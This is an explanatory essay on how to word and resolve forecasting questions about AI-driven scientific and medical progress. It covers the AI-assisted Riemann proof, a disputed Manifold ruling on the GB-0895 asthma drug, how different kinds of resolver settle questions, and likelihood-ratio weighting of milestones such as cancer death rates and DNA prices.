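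The lenient reading seems closer to the purpose of the question, which is to measure what AI can do, not how fast Clay works. The choice can wait, because the first deadline is more than a year away and Clay may have made a clearer statement by then. The criteria also don't specify which date counts. If a proof exists by 2027 but Clay accepts it in 2031, the answer is yes for all three deadlines if the date of the proof counts, but only for the 2040 deadline if the date of acceptance does.

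The vote on AI's contribution looks easier to predict. Specialists would probably agree that Claude's part was original and important. It is less clear whether people could have produced it without AI, because the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a different proof without AI. His draft runs to more than 900 pages, and Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself describes it as far from ready, with a number of problems. If Masullo repairs it, a panelist could argue that people were about to prove the hypothesis anyway. Another could reply that LEAP's statement concerns the AI-assisted part of this proof, which Masullo's work doesn't resemble. The second reading follows the wording more closely, but almost any unusual proof would pass under it. Adding a time limit to the statement would help, such as "would probably have taken people at least five more years".

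The panel would also depend heavily on Alpöge's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which criticizes the announcement, argues that no human being can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. Specialists can't easily judge which ideas mattered most in an argument nobody has fully understood, though that is no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. Records of Alpöge's sessions with Claude would be better evidence than his recollection.

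Another Millennium problem could settle LEAP's question first. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had hours earlier described his own progress with Alpöge, which built on a research program started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Clay's rules let it include the author of crucial earlier work in an award. LEAP's criteria have no such provision, so the five specialists would have to decide how much of OpenAI's solution was original.

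### How other questions would treat the same proof

Several platforms had questions that the Riemann proof might satisfy, and the answers depend mostly on the wording. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof meets neither condition, because Alpöge guided the work and no journal has published it. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* has a separate answer for collaboration between humans and AI, which fits much better, but it also requires publication in a prestigious journal. If none publishes the proof in time, the correct answer will be "No proof", even though the proof exists and computers have checked it.

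Other rules err in the opposite direction. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, which had a deadline at the end of 2025, would have resolved yes if an AI had simply written out a proof that a human had already found. *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, also on Manifold, resolves yes if OpenAI's researchers claim a proof in a public document, provided that nobody released a valid proof earlier. Since Anthropic's proof came first, a later one from OpenAI wouldn't count.

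The best solution to the problem of dates is in Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*. A valid proof counts from the day someone posts it, but the market stays open long afterwards so that mathematicians can dispute the proof. Confirmation can then come years after the proof without changing the answer, and biomedical questions need this arrangement even more.

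Forecasters on these platforms did poorly. Williams reports that superforecasters on LEAP's panel gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. On Metaculus, the forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July and 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

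### Why biology is harder

Lean checked the Riemann proof in about a day, but no program can check a claim that a drug protects the retina, because that depends on how cells and people respond. A laboratory has to run the experiment, another has to repeat it, and a result in cultured cells may still fail in animals or patients. The importance of a biomedical discovery also takes longer to establish. Mathematicians knew before November 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would matter, but biologists needed decades to see what CRISPR was good for.

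Originality is also harder to judge in biology than in mathematics. Before 2026, an AI had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. But millions of biology papers contain partial results, suggestions and negative findings, and an AI trained on them may combine two hints that specialists had already noticed. Whether this counts as a discovery is partly a matter of taste, since human biologists work in much the same way.

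In May 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, described an AI system called Robin that had proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, suggested helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and proposed drugs to test. People ran the experiments, and Robin analyzed the data and suggested what to do next. The best candidate was ripasudil, an eye drop already sold in Japan for glaucoma. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which pointed to a possible new drug target.

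FutureHouse's researchers wrote that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. They may be right, but a 2015 paper in *Cell Reports* had already linked the disease to ROCK, the group of enzymes that ripasudil blocks. The finding may therefore be new if a question describes it as "ripasudil for dry macular degeneration", but not if it describes it as "a ROCK inhibitor for macular degeneration". The tests were also in cultured cells, which can't show that the drug preserves anyone's sight, so a question that required evidence of benefit in patients would have to wait for a trial.

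**Google's AI co-scientist.** In February 2025 Google presented a system in which several AI agents propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria, a problem they had solved after years of work but had not yet published. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer, that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses and uses them to enter new hosts.

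*New Scientist* then reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team, which described how this DNA takes tails from viruses. The AI still had to make the last step, from one source of tails to many, but that was a much smaller step than early reports suggested. In any case, this can't count as a discovery by AI, because people had made it first. It is better used as evidence of the AI's ability. An unpublished answer is an excellent test of ability because the researchers know the answer and the AI can't have read it.

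Google also reported that the co-scientist had suggested drugs for liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, and that some worked in laboratory-grown liver tissue. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotech company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. If he is right, the finding would fail LEAP's test of originality even if the laboratory results were sound.

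None of the three would clearly pass all of LEAP's conditions. A biomedical version of the question could keep its structure and add the confirmation that Lean provides in mathematics:

> By 31 December 2032, will an AI system have proposed a biomedical finding that meets the following conditions? Two laboratories with no stake in the system must confirm the finding by the end of 2035. At least three of five specialists must also agree on each of these points: the finding is original, it is important, and people would probably have taken at least five more years to make it.

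The first date applies to the AI's proposal and the second to its confirmation. The specialists should see the system's instructions and original output, along with a search of earlier papers and patents, so that nobody can redescribe the finding more narrowly afterwards. The writer still needs to set a standard for "important". To test Amodei's claim, the writer could ask whether the finding matters at least as much as CAR-T, one of his examples, though very few findings in any decade would meet that standard. Counting the findings that met a lower standard would be more informative, provided someone applied the same standard to discoveries made without AI.

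### A paper written by AI

The Metaculus question *When will an AI-written paper first get published* is about publication in one of the top 50 scientific journals in Scimago's citation-based ranking. In January 2025, its 22 forecasters gave a median date of June 2029, with a 25% chance of it happening before March 2026 and a 25% chance of it not happening until after June 2034.

Publication in a top journal is easy to verify and is some evidence of importance. But whoever writes a paper may not have made the discovery it reports. An AI could write up a human team's discovery, or people could write up one made by an AI. Many of the highest-ranked journals also specialize in reviews of existing research, so an AI could meet the literal condition with a good summary that contained no discovery.

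The question also depends on authorship, which has little to do with science. If journals don't accept AI as an author, a paper written entirely by an AI may carry only human names, and the resolver may never learn that an AI wrote it. A biomedical milestone would be better based on who proposed the hypothesis and who interpreted the data, regardless of who wrote the paper.

### The Marcus–Brundage wager

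At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies' claims, made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. One task is to make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement.

This wording sets demanding requirements for both a discovery's importance and the AI's share of the credit. The term "Nobel-caliber" means judges don't have to wait for an actual Nobel Prize, but they will have to guess whether a recent discovery deserves one. "Little or no human involvement" is much stricter than LEAP's condition, which allows people to do most of the work as long as the AI's part was necessary.

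The wager was still open in December 2026, with about a year to run. The Riemann proof is the strongest candidate so far for the discovery task, but it probably falls short. Alpöge chose the direction and guided Claude to the right setting, which is more than a little involvement. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would also have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery. Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will change other areas of mathematics.

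Brundage can win the bet without the discovery task, so readers will learn little about discovery from the overall result. Two other tasks, writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays, must also be done with little or no human involvement. He can miss two of the ten tasks and still win, so he needs at least one of these three, and it could be the screenplay. A milestone for science should therefore rest on the judges' verdict on the discovery task alone.

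## Who decides, and how disputed questions were settled

Someone has to apply a question's criteria, however carefully they are worded. In December 2025, the creator of a Manifold question about an AI-designed drug resolved it "yes", although the written criteria did not support that answer. Traders argued about the ruling on the question's page. The drug's developer has since published details of how far the trial had got, so readers can check who was right.

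### The GB-0895 question

Manifold's *Will a drug designed with significant contribution from an AlphaFold-like system pass* had six numbered criteria, covering the AI system, its contribution, the trial, the drug's likely revenue, the countries involved and the public evidence. The third required the drug to "complete Phase I trials in humans" with acceptable safety, and a closing rule required the trial to end by 31 December 2025. The creator planned to settle the question a month after that deadline, to allow for late announcements.

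In spring 2025 traders thought the market was unlikely to resolve yes. The market page showed 19% in mid-April and 20% in late May, although the May version also records an earlier trade that pushed the price from 86% to 90%. One trader had suggested a malaria vaccine already in Phase 2 as a candidate, because AlphaFold 2 had helped determine the structure of the protein the vaccine targets. But the trader could not find a direct link between AlphaFold and the vaccine itself.

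In September, Generate:Biomedicines (2025) announced that it would present Phase 1 results for GB-0895, the asthma antibody it had optimized with AI. Traders then noticed that the company was moving directly to Phase 3. By 14 December, the day before the ruling, the market page showed 68%.

One trader had sold "yes" shares after noticing that the Phase 1 trial wasn't due to end until May 2027. The trader agreed that the drug had met the spirit of the question, but wasn't sure whether it had met the letter, or which one the creator would follow. The price probably reflected the same doubt. The trial's end date was already public, so traders were partly forecasting how one person would read the rules.

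On 15 December the creator resolved the question as yes, for four reasons. The Phase 3 trial had appeared on what the creator called the FDA website. The company had sounded very confident in its press release. No bad news had followed. And Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model, had found that the drug met every criterion except passing Phase 1, which "technically didn't happen". The creator considered that criterion at least 90% satisfied and called yes a fair resolution. A trader who had lost play money on the question agreed.

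### The spirit and the letter

Supporters of a yes argued that Phase 1 exists to find out whether people can take a drug safely, and that Generate would hardly have started Phase 3 if they couldn't. In *GB-0895, a high-affinity anti-TSLP mAb*, Singh, Szenes and colleagues (2025) followed 80 people for at least 26 weeks after one dose of the drug or a placebo, and attributed no serious health problems to the drug.

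The trial was also still running for reasons largely unrelated to doubts about safety. Generate designed GB-0895 to work for six months per injection, and the body takes about 98 days to clear half of a dose. The trial tracks side effects for 500 days, by which time about 3% of a dose remains. A short-acting pill would need much less follow-up, so the last-day rule penalized GB-0895 for lasting as long as Generate designed it to. Generate also included people with a second lung disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which probably kept the trial open longer.

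These are good reasons to think that the question had a bad rule, but the rule was clear. A forecaster who read it, looked up the trial and gave a 5% chance of a "yes" would have earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025 if the question had resolved "no". The "yes" ruling made that score 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. The ruling also left a false record that an AI-designed drug completed Phase 1 in 2025, which can mislead anyone who later uses resolved questions to measure AI progress.

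The creator also misidentified what was missing, which was the rest of the trial. According to the ruling, the company lacked only a formal "stamp of approval" from the FDA, but the FDA doesn't approve completed Phase 1 trials. The website the creator cited, ClinicalTrials.gov, is a registry run by the US National Library of Medicine where companies list their own trials, so a listing there doesn't show whether the FDA is satisfied with the earlier results.

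The same registry's entry for the Phase 1 trial, *A Study to Investigate GB-0895 in Adults With Mild to Moderate Asthma*, last updated in November 2025, listed the trial as active, with a completion date of May 2027. The last participant is due to make a final visit on that date, according to a copy of the entry on Syfrah (2025).

Later evidence confirms the trial continued into 2026. Generate Biomedicines' *Form 8-K* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator in August, describes the Phase 1 trial as ongoing. It includes asthma results up to 26 January 2026, with 56 of the 97 asthma participants still in the study.

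| Requirement | Evidence | Met by GB-0895? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI predicts protein structures or designs proteins at least about as well as AlphaFold 2 | Generate used its own machine-learning platform, but the evidence traders cited didn't compare it with AlphaFold 2 | Probably |
| A paper, a patent or the developer confirms that the AI was crucial | The company describes the drug as "engineered with generative AI" | Yes |
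| The drug completed Phase 1 with acceptable safety | Safety results were good, but the trial was unfinished | No |
| Likely lifetime revenue is at least $1 billion | An existing drug with the same target earns almost that much in a year | Yes |
| The trial took place in an eligible country | It had eight sites in Britain, Germany and the United States | Yes |
| Public evidence of all the above existed by 31 January 2026 | Nothing showed that the trial was complete | No |
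| The trial's last day fell in 2025 | The last visit was due in May 2027 | No |

The answer should therefore have been no, unless another drug qualified. A better rule would have required the developer to report acceptable safety in at least 50 people and to start a later-phase trial. GB-0895 would have met that rule if Phase 3 began by the deadline, and nobody would have had to choose between the question's intent and its wording.

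### Chatbots as advisers

Traders and the creator consulted several AI models. GPT-5 Pro gave one trader an 8% chance of a yes, and GPT-5.1 Pro later gave 60%. The difference may reflect news about GB-0895 as well as the change of model. Before the ruling, the creator asked Claude Opus 4.5 and a Gemini model. The creator posted screenshots of the exchange with Claude, which let others see the basis for the decision.

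Claude's most useful contribution was finding the criterion that the drug didn't meet. The creator then treated that criterion as a matter of interpretation, asked Claude a follow-up question about the spirit of the market, and reported that Claude was very confident. Consulting a model in this way is a weak safeguard, because a resolver who can choose the model, write the prompt and ask follow-up questions can probably get support for either answer.

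a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, an article in an investment firm's newsletter, argues for using AI models as judges. It also argues that traders need to know exactly how a question will resolve before they bet. An AI judge would meet that standard only if the question named the model and the prompt in advance. It should also have to give a separate answer for each criterion, because an overall impression can hide a single failure.

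### Other kinds of resolver

A different resolver might have reached a different answer on GB-0895. The table compares the main types.

| Resolver | What it does well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The question's creator (Manifold) | Decides quickly and knows what the question was for | One person can set aside the written rules |
| Platform staff (Metaculus) | Apply one policy to all questions and can annul bad ones | An annulled question gives forecasters no score |
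| Token holders (Polymarket) | Let people outside the company settle a dispute | Voters may have bet on the outcome |
| The exchange (Kalshi) | Makes one identifiable company responsible | The company interprets its own contracts |
| Appointed experts (LEAP) | Can judge originality and importance | The answer may depend on who picks them |
| The panel's later estimates (LEAP) | Provide a figure when nobody publishes one | Panelists help to decide whether they were right |
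| Scores based on other forecasters' answers (an option for LEAP) | Reward effort on questions that nobody can settle | Forecasters can do well by sharing a mistake |

Metaculus tells its administrators to follow the written criteria whenever possible, and the background section of a question doesn't override them. Administrators can close a question without an outcome by calling it "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, or by annulling it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Neither option suits the GB-0895 question, because the facts and the last-day rule were both clear, so the answer under this policy would have been no.

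If a named source stops publishing, the administrators try to find an equivalent. For example, if the CDC stopped reporting cancer death rates, the administrators might use another agency's figures. They can also correct a resolution that turns out to be wrong. But they require stronger evidence from people who first complain about the wording after a question has closed, which gives forecasters a reason to point out flaws early.

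Some flaws are hard to repair. One Metaculus question was about whether Facebook would introduce a feature before 2026 to explain its news feed recommendations. Facebook had introduced one before the question opened, but the author didn't know, and the question resolved as ambiguous. A question about the first FDA approval of an AI-discovered drug could have the same problem, because the 2022 approval of baricitinib for COVID-19 already counts under a loose definition of "AI-discovered".

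Metaculus also warns against questions that can realistically only resolve yes or be annulled. One example is whether AI secretly helped to discover a drug, since a leaked document could confirm it but almost nothing could rule it out. Forecasters who know that the question won't resolve no have an incentive to answer 99%.

The choice of resolver matters more when real money is at stake. On Polymarket, disputes have gone to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. Holders with more tokens get more votes, and they can also bet on the question they are deciding. a16z crypto points out that even if these voters act fairly, the apparent conflict of interest undermines trust. In a dispute like the one over GB-0895, voters would also need to know how to read a trial registry. Kalshi decides disputes itself, so a trader who disagrees has to persuade the company that wrote the contract.

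### Experts and resolution councils

LEAP's organizers prefer published data and turn to outside experts when those data are inadequate. For a question about FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, Murphy and colleagues listed in advance what would make the published results unusable. For example, the test's owner might change the problems or stop publishing scores, or the problems might have appeared in a model's training data. If neither the owner nor a contractor could run the original test, at least three experts from outside the panel would help settle the question. A cancer question could include a similar list, starting with a change in how officials record causes of death.

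Some questions have no suitable data from the start. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, collected reasons why AI is hard to forecast and suggested ways forward. A related proposal is a "resolution council", one or more people who give their best judgment on questions no published source can answer. Metaculus uses these councils for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the platform. The question lists the council members, and Metaculus may appoint a replacement if one is unavailable.

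A council of psychiatrists would suit Amodei's prediction that most mental illness can probably be cured, because its members could examine treatment records and long-term studies as well as surveys of symptoms. Forecasters would have to predict the psychiatrists' opinions as well as medical progress. To make this easier, the council could rule on a few invented cases before forecasting begins, such as a patient who has been well for five years but still takes medication. If the deadline is ten or more years away, the question should specify who will choose new members.

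### When the panel supplies the answer

If LEAP's organizers can't get an answer from data or outside research, they plan to ask the panelists on the resolution date for their best estimates. Murphy and colleagues call these estimates "nowcasts" and cite earlier research in which combined expert estimates proved accurate. Nowcasts could work for the share of new drugs that AI substantially helped to discover, which no agency publishes. But LEAP's experts mostly know AI rather than medicine, and someone who forecast little progress in 2025 might be slow to recognize it in 2035.

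Forecasters can also be scored without a known outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with scores for how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. In one version, called reciprocal scoring, organizers divide forecasters into two groups and score each person on how closely they predict the other group's median. To do well, a forecaster has to predict what other careful people would conclude from the evidence.

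None of LEAP's first three surveys used this kind of scoring, but it could help with the baseline problem, since no ordinary score can reward a good estimate of cancer deaths in a 2040 without powerful AI. However, forecasters score best by matching the consensus. Someone who thinks AI prevented 10% of cancer deaths, but expects the other group to say 30%, would score best by answering 30%. The method can produce a careful estimate of the baseline, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether medicine has reached a milestone.

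### Two problems in LEAP's own questions

LEAP's third survey included a question about what percentage of weekly teaching time American schoolchildren would spend using AI-powered tutoring or teaching tools. Murphy and colleagues left the question out of their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways, even though the researchers had vetted it extensively. For example, the wording doesn't make clear whether all thirty children in a class, or none of them, count as using an AI tool when their teacher runs a lesson with it.

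LEAP asks panelists to explain their forecasts in writing, which makes misreadings like this easier to detect. A platform that collected only numbers could have published a median without noticing that the forecasters were answering different questions. The term "AI-discovered drug" caused similar confusion in the second survey, but the researchers kept that question, so its medians warrant more caution.

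The second problem was the wording of a headline result. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the "rapid" scenario for AI progress. But the survey question was what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario at the end of 2030, so the average expert was predicting that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", not giving the scenario a 23% probability. Readers noticed the mismatch, and the researchers corrected the wording.

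The expected share of votes for "rapid" can differ a lot from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 10% will choose it otherwise. If p is the expert's probability of rapid progress, the expected share of votes is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Setting this equal to 23% gives p ≈ 16%. Another expert who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but expects 23% of panelists to say that it was, would give the same survey answer. Some panelists may also have simply given the chance of rapid progress, so nobody can recover the true probabilities from the results.

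This affects any calculation that uses the 23% as a probability, such as one that combines forecasts for a cancer milestone under slow, moderate and rapid progress. It also affects questions that are conditional on the vote. If 40% of panelists choose "moderate", 35% "rapid" and 25% "slow", it isn't clear what "the average panelist" thinks. A question writer should specify a rule, such as using the scenario with the most votes.

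The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP later asked panelists about the scenario more directly, in a survey of their timelines for rapid AI progress.

### A drafting checklist

1. Check how the event works in practice before making it a condition. The GB-0895 rule required the trial to end, but a trial of a long-acting drug can stay open long after it has produced good safety results.
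2. State whether the written rules or the purpose of the question takes priority if they conflict. Traders on the GB-0895 question had to guess.
3. Name the record that decides each criterion, and require the resolver to consult it. The registry entry for Phase 1 would have settled the GB-0895 dispute in a minute.
4. Require a separate ruling on every criterion. "At least 90%" complete is still incomplete.
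5. Bar the resolver from betting on the question. Holders of UMA tokens could vote on outcomes in which they had a stake.
6. If an AI model will advise or decide, name the model and the prompt in advance. The GB-0895 creator chose both just before the ruling.
7. Search for earlier events that already meet the criteria. The author of the Facebook question missed one.
8. Ask several people to explain the question in their own words before it opens. LEAP's researchers discovered only afterwards that forecasters had read the classroom question in opposing ways.
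9. Ask for the same quantity that the results will report. LEAP asked for a share of votes and first reported it as a probability.
10. Specify what happens if a source disappears or changes its methods, as LEAP did for FrontierMath.

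## Assembling a list and reading its results

A set of well-worded questions can test Amodei's prediction only if each result has its own weight. By 2035 some questions will have resolved yes and others no, and a simple count of the yeses would treat the approval of a drug that was nearly certain to succeed as equal to a steep fall in cancer deaths.

### How much one milestone is worth

The evidential weight of a milestone depends on how much likelier it is if the compression claim is true than if the baseline trend merely continues. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

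> Likelihood ratio = (chance of reaching the milestone if the claim is true) ÷ (chance of reaching it if the trend continues)

A ratio of 1 means that reaching the milestone is no evidence for or against the claim. For any other ratio, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio. Someone who gives the claim a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, and reaching a milestone with a ratio of 5 changes them to 5 to 9, or about 36%. Missing a milestone is also evidence, and its ratio is the chance of missing it if the claim is true divided by the chance of missing it if the claim is false.

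One possible milestone is the approval of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, in 2027. The drug has strong trial results, and the FDA has given it a priority review, pharmaphorum reports, so approval is very likely whatever AI does next. Reasonable chances might be 95% if the claim is true and 94% if it isn't, and even that gap is on the large side because the compound was identified in 2020. The ratio is about 1.01, so an approval would be almost no evidence of a century of progress in a decade.

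Suppose the US cancer death rate falls by 15% a year from 2032 to 2035. The total fall would be 39%, compared with about 4% on the recent trend, and the yearly pace is roughly what would be needed to fit a century of that trend into ten years. If the claim is true, the chance of such a fall might be 30%, since new treatments could take longer to reach patients. If the trend continues, the chance might be 0.1%, mainly to allow for a statistical error or an unforeseen cause. The ratio of the two chances is then 300. Putting the second chance at 1% would give a ratio of 30, which is still strong evidence.

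The table adds an early sign, a tenfold fall in the price of made-to-order DNA by 2030. All the chances are rough judgments.

| | Zasocitinib approved in 2027 | Cancer death rate falls 15% a year for three years | DNA price falls tenfold by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if the claim is true | 95% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance if the trend continues | 94% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.01 | 300 | 5 |
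| A 10% belief in the claim becomes, after a yes | 10.1% | 97% | 36% |
| The same belief becomes, after a no | 8.5% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Average change in belief, in percentage points | 0.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The last row weights the two possible changes by how likely each answer is. By this measure, the DNA price is a slightly better question than the cancer death rate, despite its much lower ratio, because a yes is much more likely. A list of only spectacular outcomes would probably produce a long run of noes, each barely changing anyone's mind.

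McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used a related measure, value of information, for questions about whether AI will cause human extinction. They asked 24 experts and superforecasters to name events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change their forecasts, then turned the answers into 75 questions. When eight superforecasters rated a selection of these, the questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms. Eight raters is a small group, but the method would transfer easily to medicine. Biologists who do and don't believe Amodei could each name the results that would change their minds, though that many interviews would take a lot of work.

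### Early signs in the laboratory

Amodei's argument depends on faster discovery, so the first effects should appear in laboratories. In November 2024, the biology writer Niko McCarty replied to Amodei in *Levers for Biological Progress* that many of the bottlenecks are physical rather than computational. He focused on slow experiments and the difficulty of measuring what happens inside cells.

Experiments are slow partly because living things take time to grow. Molecular biologists constantly clone DNA, which means copying a gene, joining it into a loop and inserting it into cells. This takes up to a week. *E. coli*, the bacterium they usually use, doubles every 20 minutes, while *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes. McCarty estimates that using bacteria that grow twice as fast, or a method without living cells, could save a day or two.

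Cost also limits how many experiments people run. The price of synthetic DNA fell from about $20 per base (one letter of the genetic code) in 2000 to about $0.10, but has been flat or rising since 2020. A designed protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 bases, so testing one design costs hundreds of dollars. McCarty thinks another hundredfold drop in the price of DNA could be one of the best ways to speed up biology.

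Automation could make experiments faster and cheaper, but experiments often fail for reasons that a robot might miss. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing until his laboratory found, after six months, that a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket. A robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish. Finding the cause of a failure like this is a good test for Amodei's "virtual biologist".

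A complete map of the connections between neurons in a mouse's brain is a useful target for measurement tools. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that making one would take 17 years and cost $10 billion. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, hopes to develop technology that could do it for under $100 million. When McCarty wrote, the largest complete map was of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons.

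Better measurements should eventually lead to better predictions. When researchers put a gene from *Arabidopsis*, a small plant, into *E. coli*, they generally can't tell in advance whether the bacterium will make a working protein. An AI that could predict this would save them many experiments.

McCarty also argues that people could overcome these bottlenecks without AI, though AI would probably help. Cheaper DNA would therefore be moderate evidence for the claim at best. The claim could also come true without cheaper DNA, because better models might reduce the number of proteins researchers need to make.

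Amodei left clinical trials out of his essay, but his argument suggests two signs of progress to look for in them. Trials should get shorter, and more drugs should have very large effects, since he blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work.

To check whether trials have become faster, it is better to count the drugs that went from a first human dose to approval in less than six years than to average the length of trials. Drugs approved in 2035 will include many that entered trials in the mid-2020s, and these would keep the average high even if newer trials had suddenly become faster.

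The second needs a definition of "very large", such as halving deaths, or the main harm the trial measured, compared with the best existing treatment. Zasocitinib would fail this test because it left nearly two-thirds of patients without completely clear skin, compared with 86% on the older pill, a reduction of only about a quarter. Other drugs already pass. McCarty cites lenacapavir, an injection given every six months, which was "100 percent protective" against HIV in a trial of 5,300 women. A question writer would therefore have to count the drugs that passed in a few recent years before setting a threshold.

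### Nine milestones

The later outcomes have better data. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports a cancer death rate of 139.4 per 100,000 people and a life expectancy of 79.0 years. The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*, and averaged about 50 a year from 2023 to 2025.

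The list below assumes that powerful AI arrives on 1 January 2028. Each question has a numerical answer, so that even a near miss provides useful information. The laboratory figures date from late 2024, and a writer should update them before the questions open.

| Question | Source that decides | Latest value | Trend value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the lowest advertised price per base for a 3,000-base gene on 31 December 2030? | Public price lists | About $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.01 or less |
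| What is the median time that 100 randomly chosen university laboratories take to clone a gene in 2030? | A commissioned survey | Up to a week | Up to a week | One day or less |
| In a blind test in 2030, for what share of 500 new gene-and-host pairs, half of which work, does an AI correctly predict whether the cell makes working protein? | An independent laboratory | No standard test | Score in a first test in 2027 | 90% or more |
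| In what year does a team publish a complete map of the connections in a mouse's brain? | A peer-reviewed paper with public data | None yet | 2040 | 2033 or earlier |
| How many novel drugs that the FDA's drug center approves in 2035 had their first human dose on or after 1 January 2030? | FDA list and trial registries | Average of 10.5 years from Phase 1 to approval | About 5 (a guess) | 30 or more |
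| How many novel drugs that the center approves in 2035 at least halved deaths, or the trial's main harm, compared with the best existing treatment? | Three trial statisticians | Not yet counted | Average for 2023–2025 | Five times that average |
| How many novel drugs does the center approve in 2035? | FDA list | 46 in 2025 | 50 | 150 or more |
| What is the age-adjusted US cancer death rate per 100,000 people in 2035? | CDC final data | 139.4 in 2024 | 118 | 76 or less |
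| What is US life expectancy at birth in 2035? | CDC final data | 79.0 in 2024 | 81 | 85 or more |

The trend values assume that the cancer rate keeps falling by 1.5% a year and that life expectancy keeps rising by 1.61 years per decade. The cancer threshold is the rate that would result if this trend continued until 2032 and the rate then fell by 15% a year. For DNA, the trend value assumes a flat price. If the long fall since 2000 resumed, the price would reach about 3 cents by 2030, so the 1-cent threshold is demanding on either assumption.

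The approvals threshold is also well above what forecasters expect. On Metaculus, 18 people answered Barnett's question *How many drugs will be approved by the FDA in 2035?* The median was 58, and the middle half ran from about 35 to 102. Anyone who expected powerful AI could have allowed for it, so these aren't pure trend forecasts.

The number of approvals also depends on how the question is worded. BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) adds ten new biologics to the 46 drugs, apparently because it includes products from the FDA center that handles vaccines and gene therapies. Amodei expects important advances in both, so a writer should also ask for that center's total.

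A new method of estimating the population can change a death rate even if the number of deaths stays the same. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports a provisional 2025 death rate for multiracial Americans that is 44% lower than in 2024, although the number of deaths in this group rose slightly. The Census Bureau had changed how it estimates the population, which altered the number that deaths are divided by. The effect on the whole country is much smaller, but each death-rate question should require the same population method for the first and last years. Final figures usually take about a year, so a deadline of December 2037 leaves time for delays.

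### Ways to misread the list

The most tempting mistake is to count related results as separate evidence. Xu and colleagues found that the death rate for each of the ten leading causes of death in the United States fell in 2024. Someone with a milestone for each cause would have scored ten out of ten, years before the start date assumed here. Life expectancy also rose by 0.6 years that year, almost four times its usual pace since the 1950s, largely because death rates fell for accidents, COVID-19, heart disease, cancer and homicide.

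A single change could also affect several drug milestones at once. If the FDA relaxed its rules in 2031, approvals would rise and trials would get shorter, even if the drugs were no better. Suppose three milestones each have a likelihood ratio of 5. Treating them as independent gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which would raise a 10% belief in the claim to 93%. If a single cause produced all three results, the second and third add almost no evidence, and the belief should rise only to about 36%. The remedy is to take related milestones in order and estimate how likely each one is, given that the earlier ones have happened.

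Easy milestones also settle first, which makes the early results look better than the whole list would. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* describes a 2026 survey of 80 people in the drug industry, which found that AI was cutting the time and cost of work before human trials by as much as 70%. But the survey data suggested only that the number of new drug programs could grow by more than 10% in three to five years, and skeptics told Axios that the failure rate for new drugs could stay around 90%. By 2030, every laboratory milestone on a list could have been met without anyone knowing whether patients were better off.

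Small early changes can also mislead. *Mid-Year Review* (Van Arnum, 2026) reports that the FDA's drug center had approved 24 new drugs by 7 July 2026, up from 19 at the middle of 2025. That is a 26% rise, but counts of about 20 often differ by five through chance alone.

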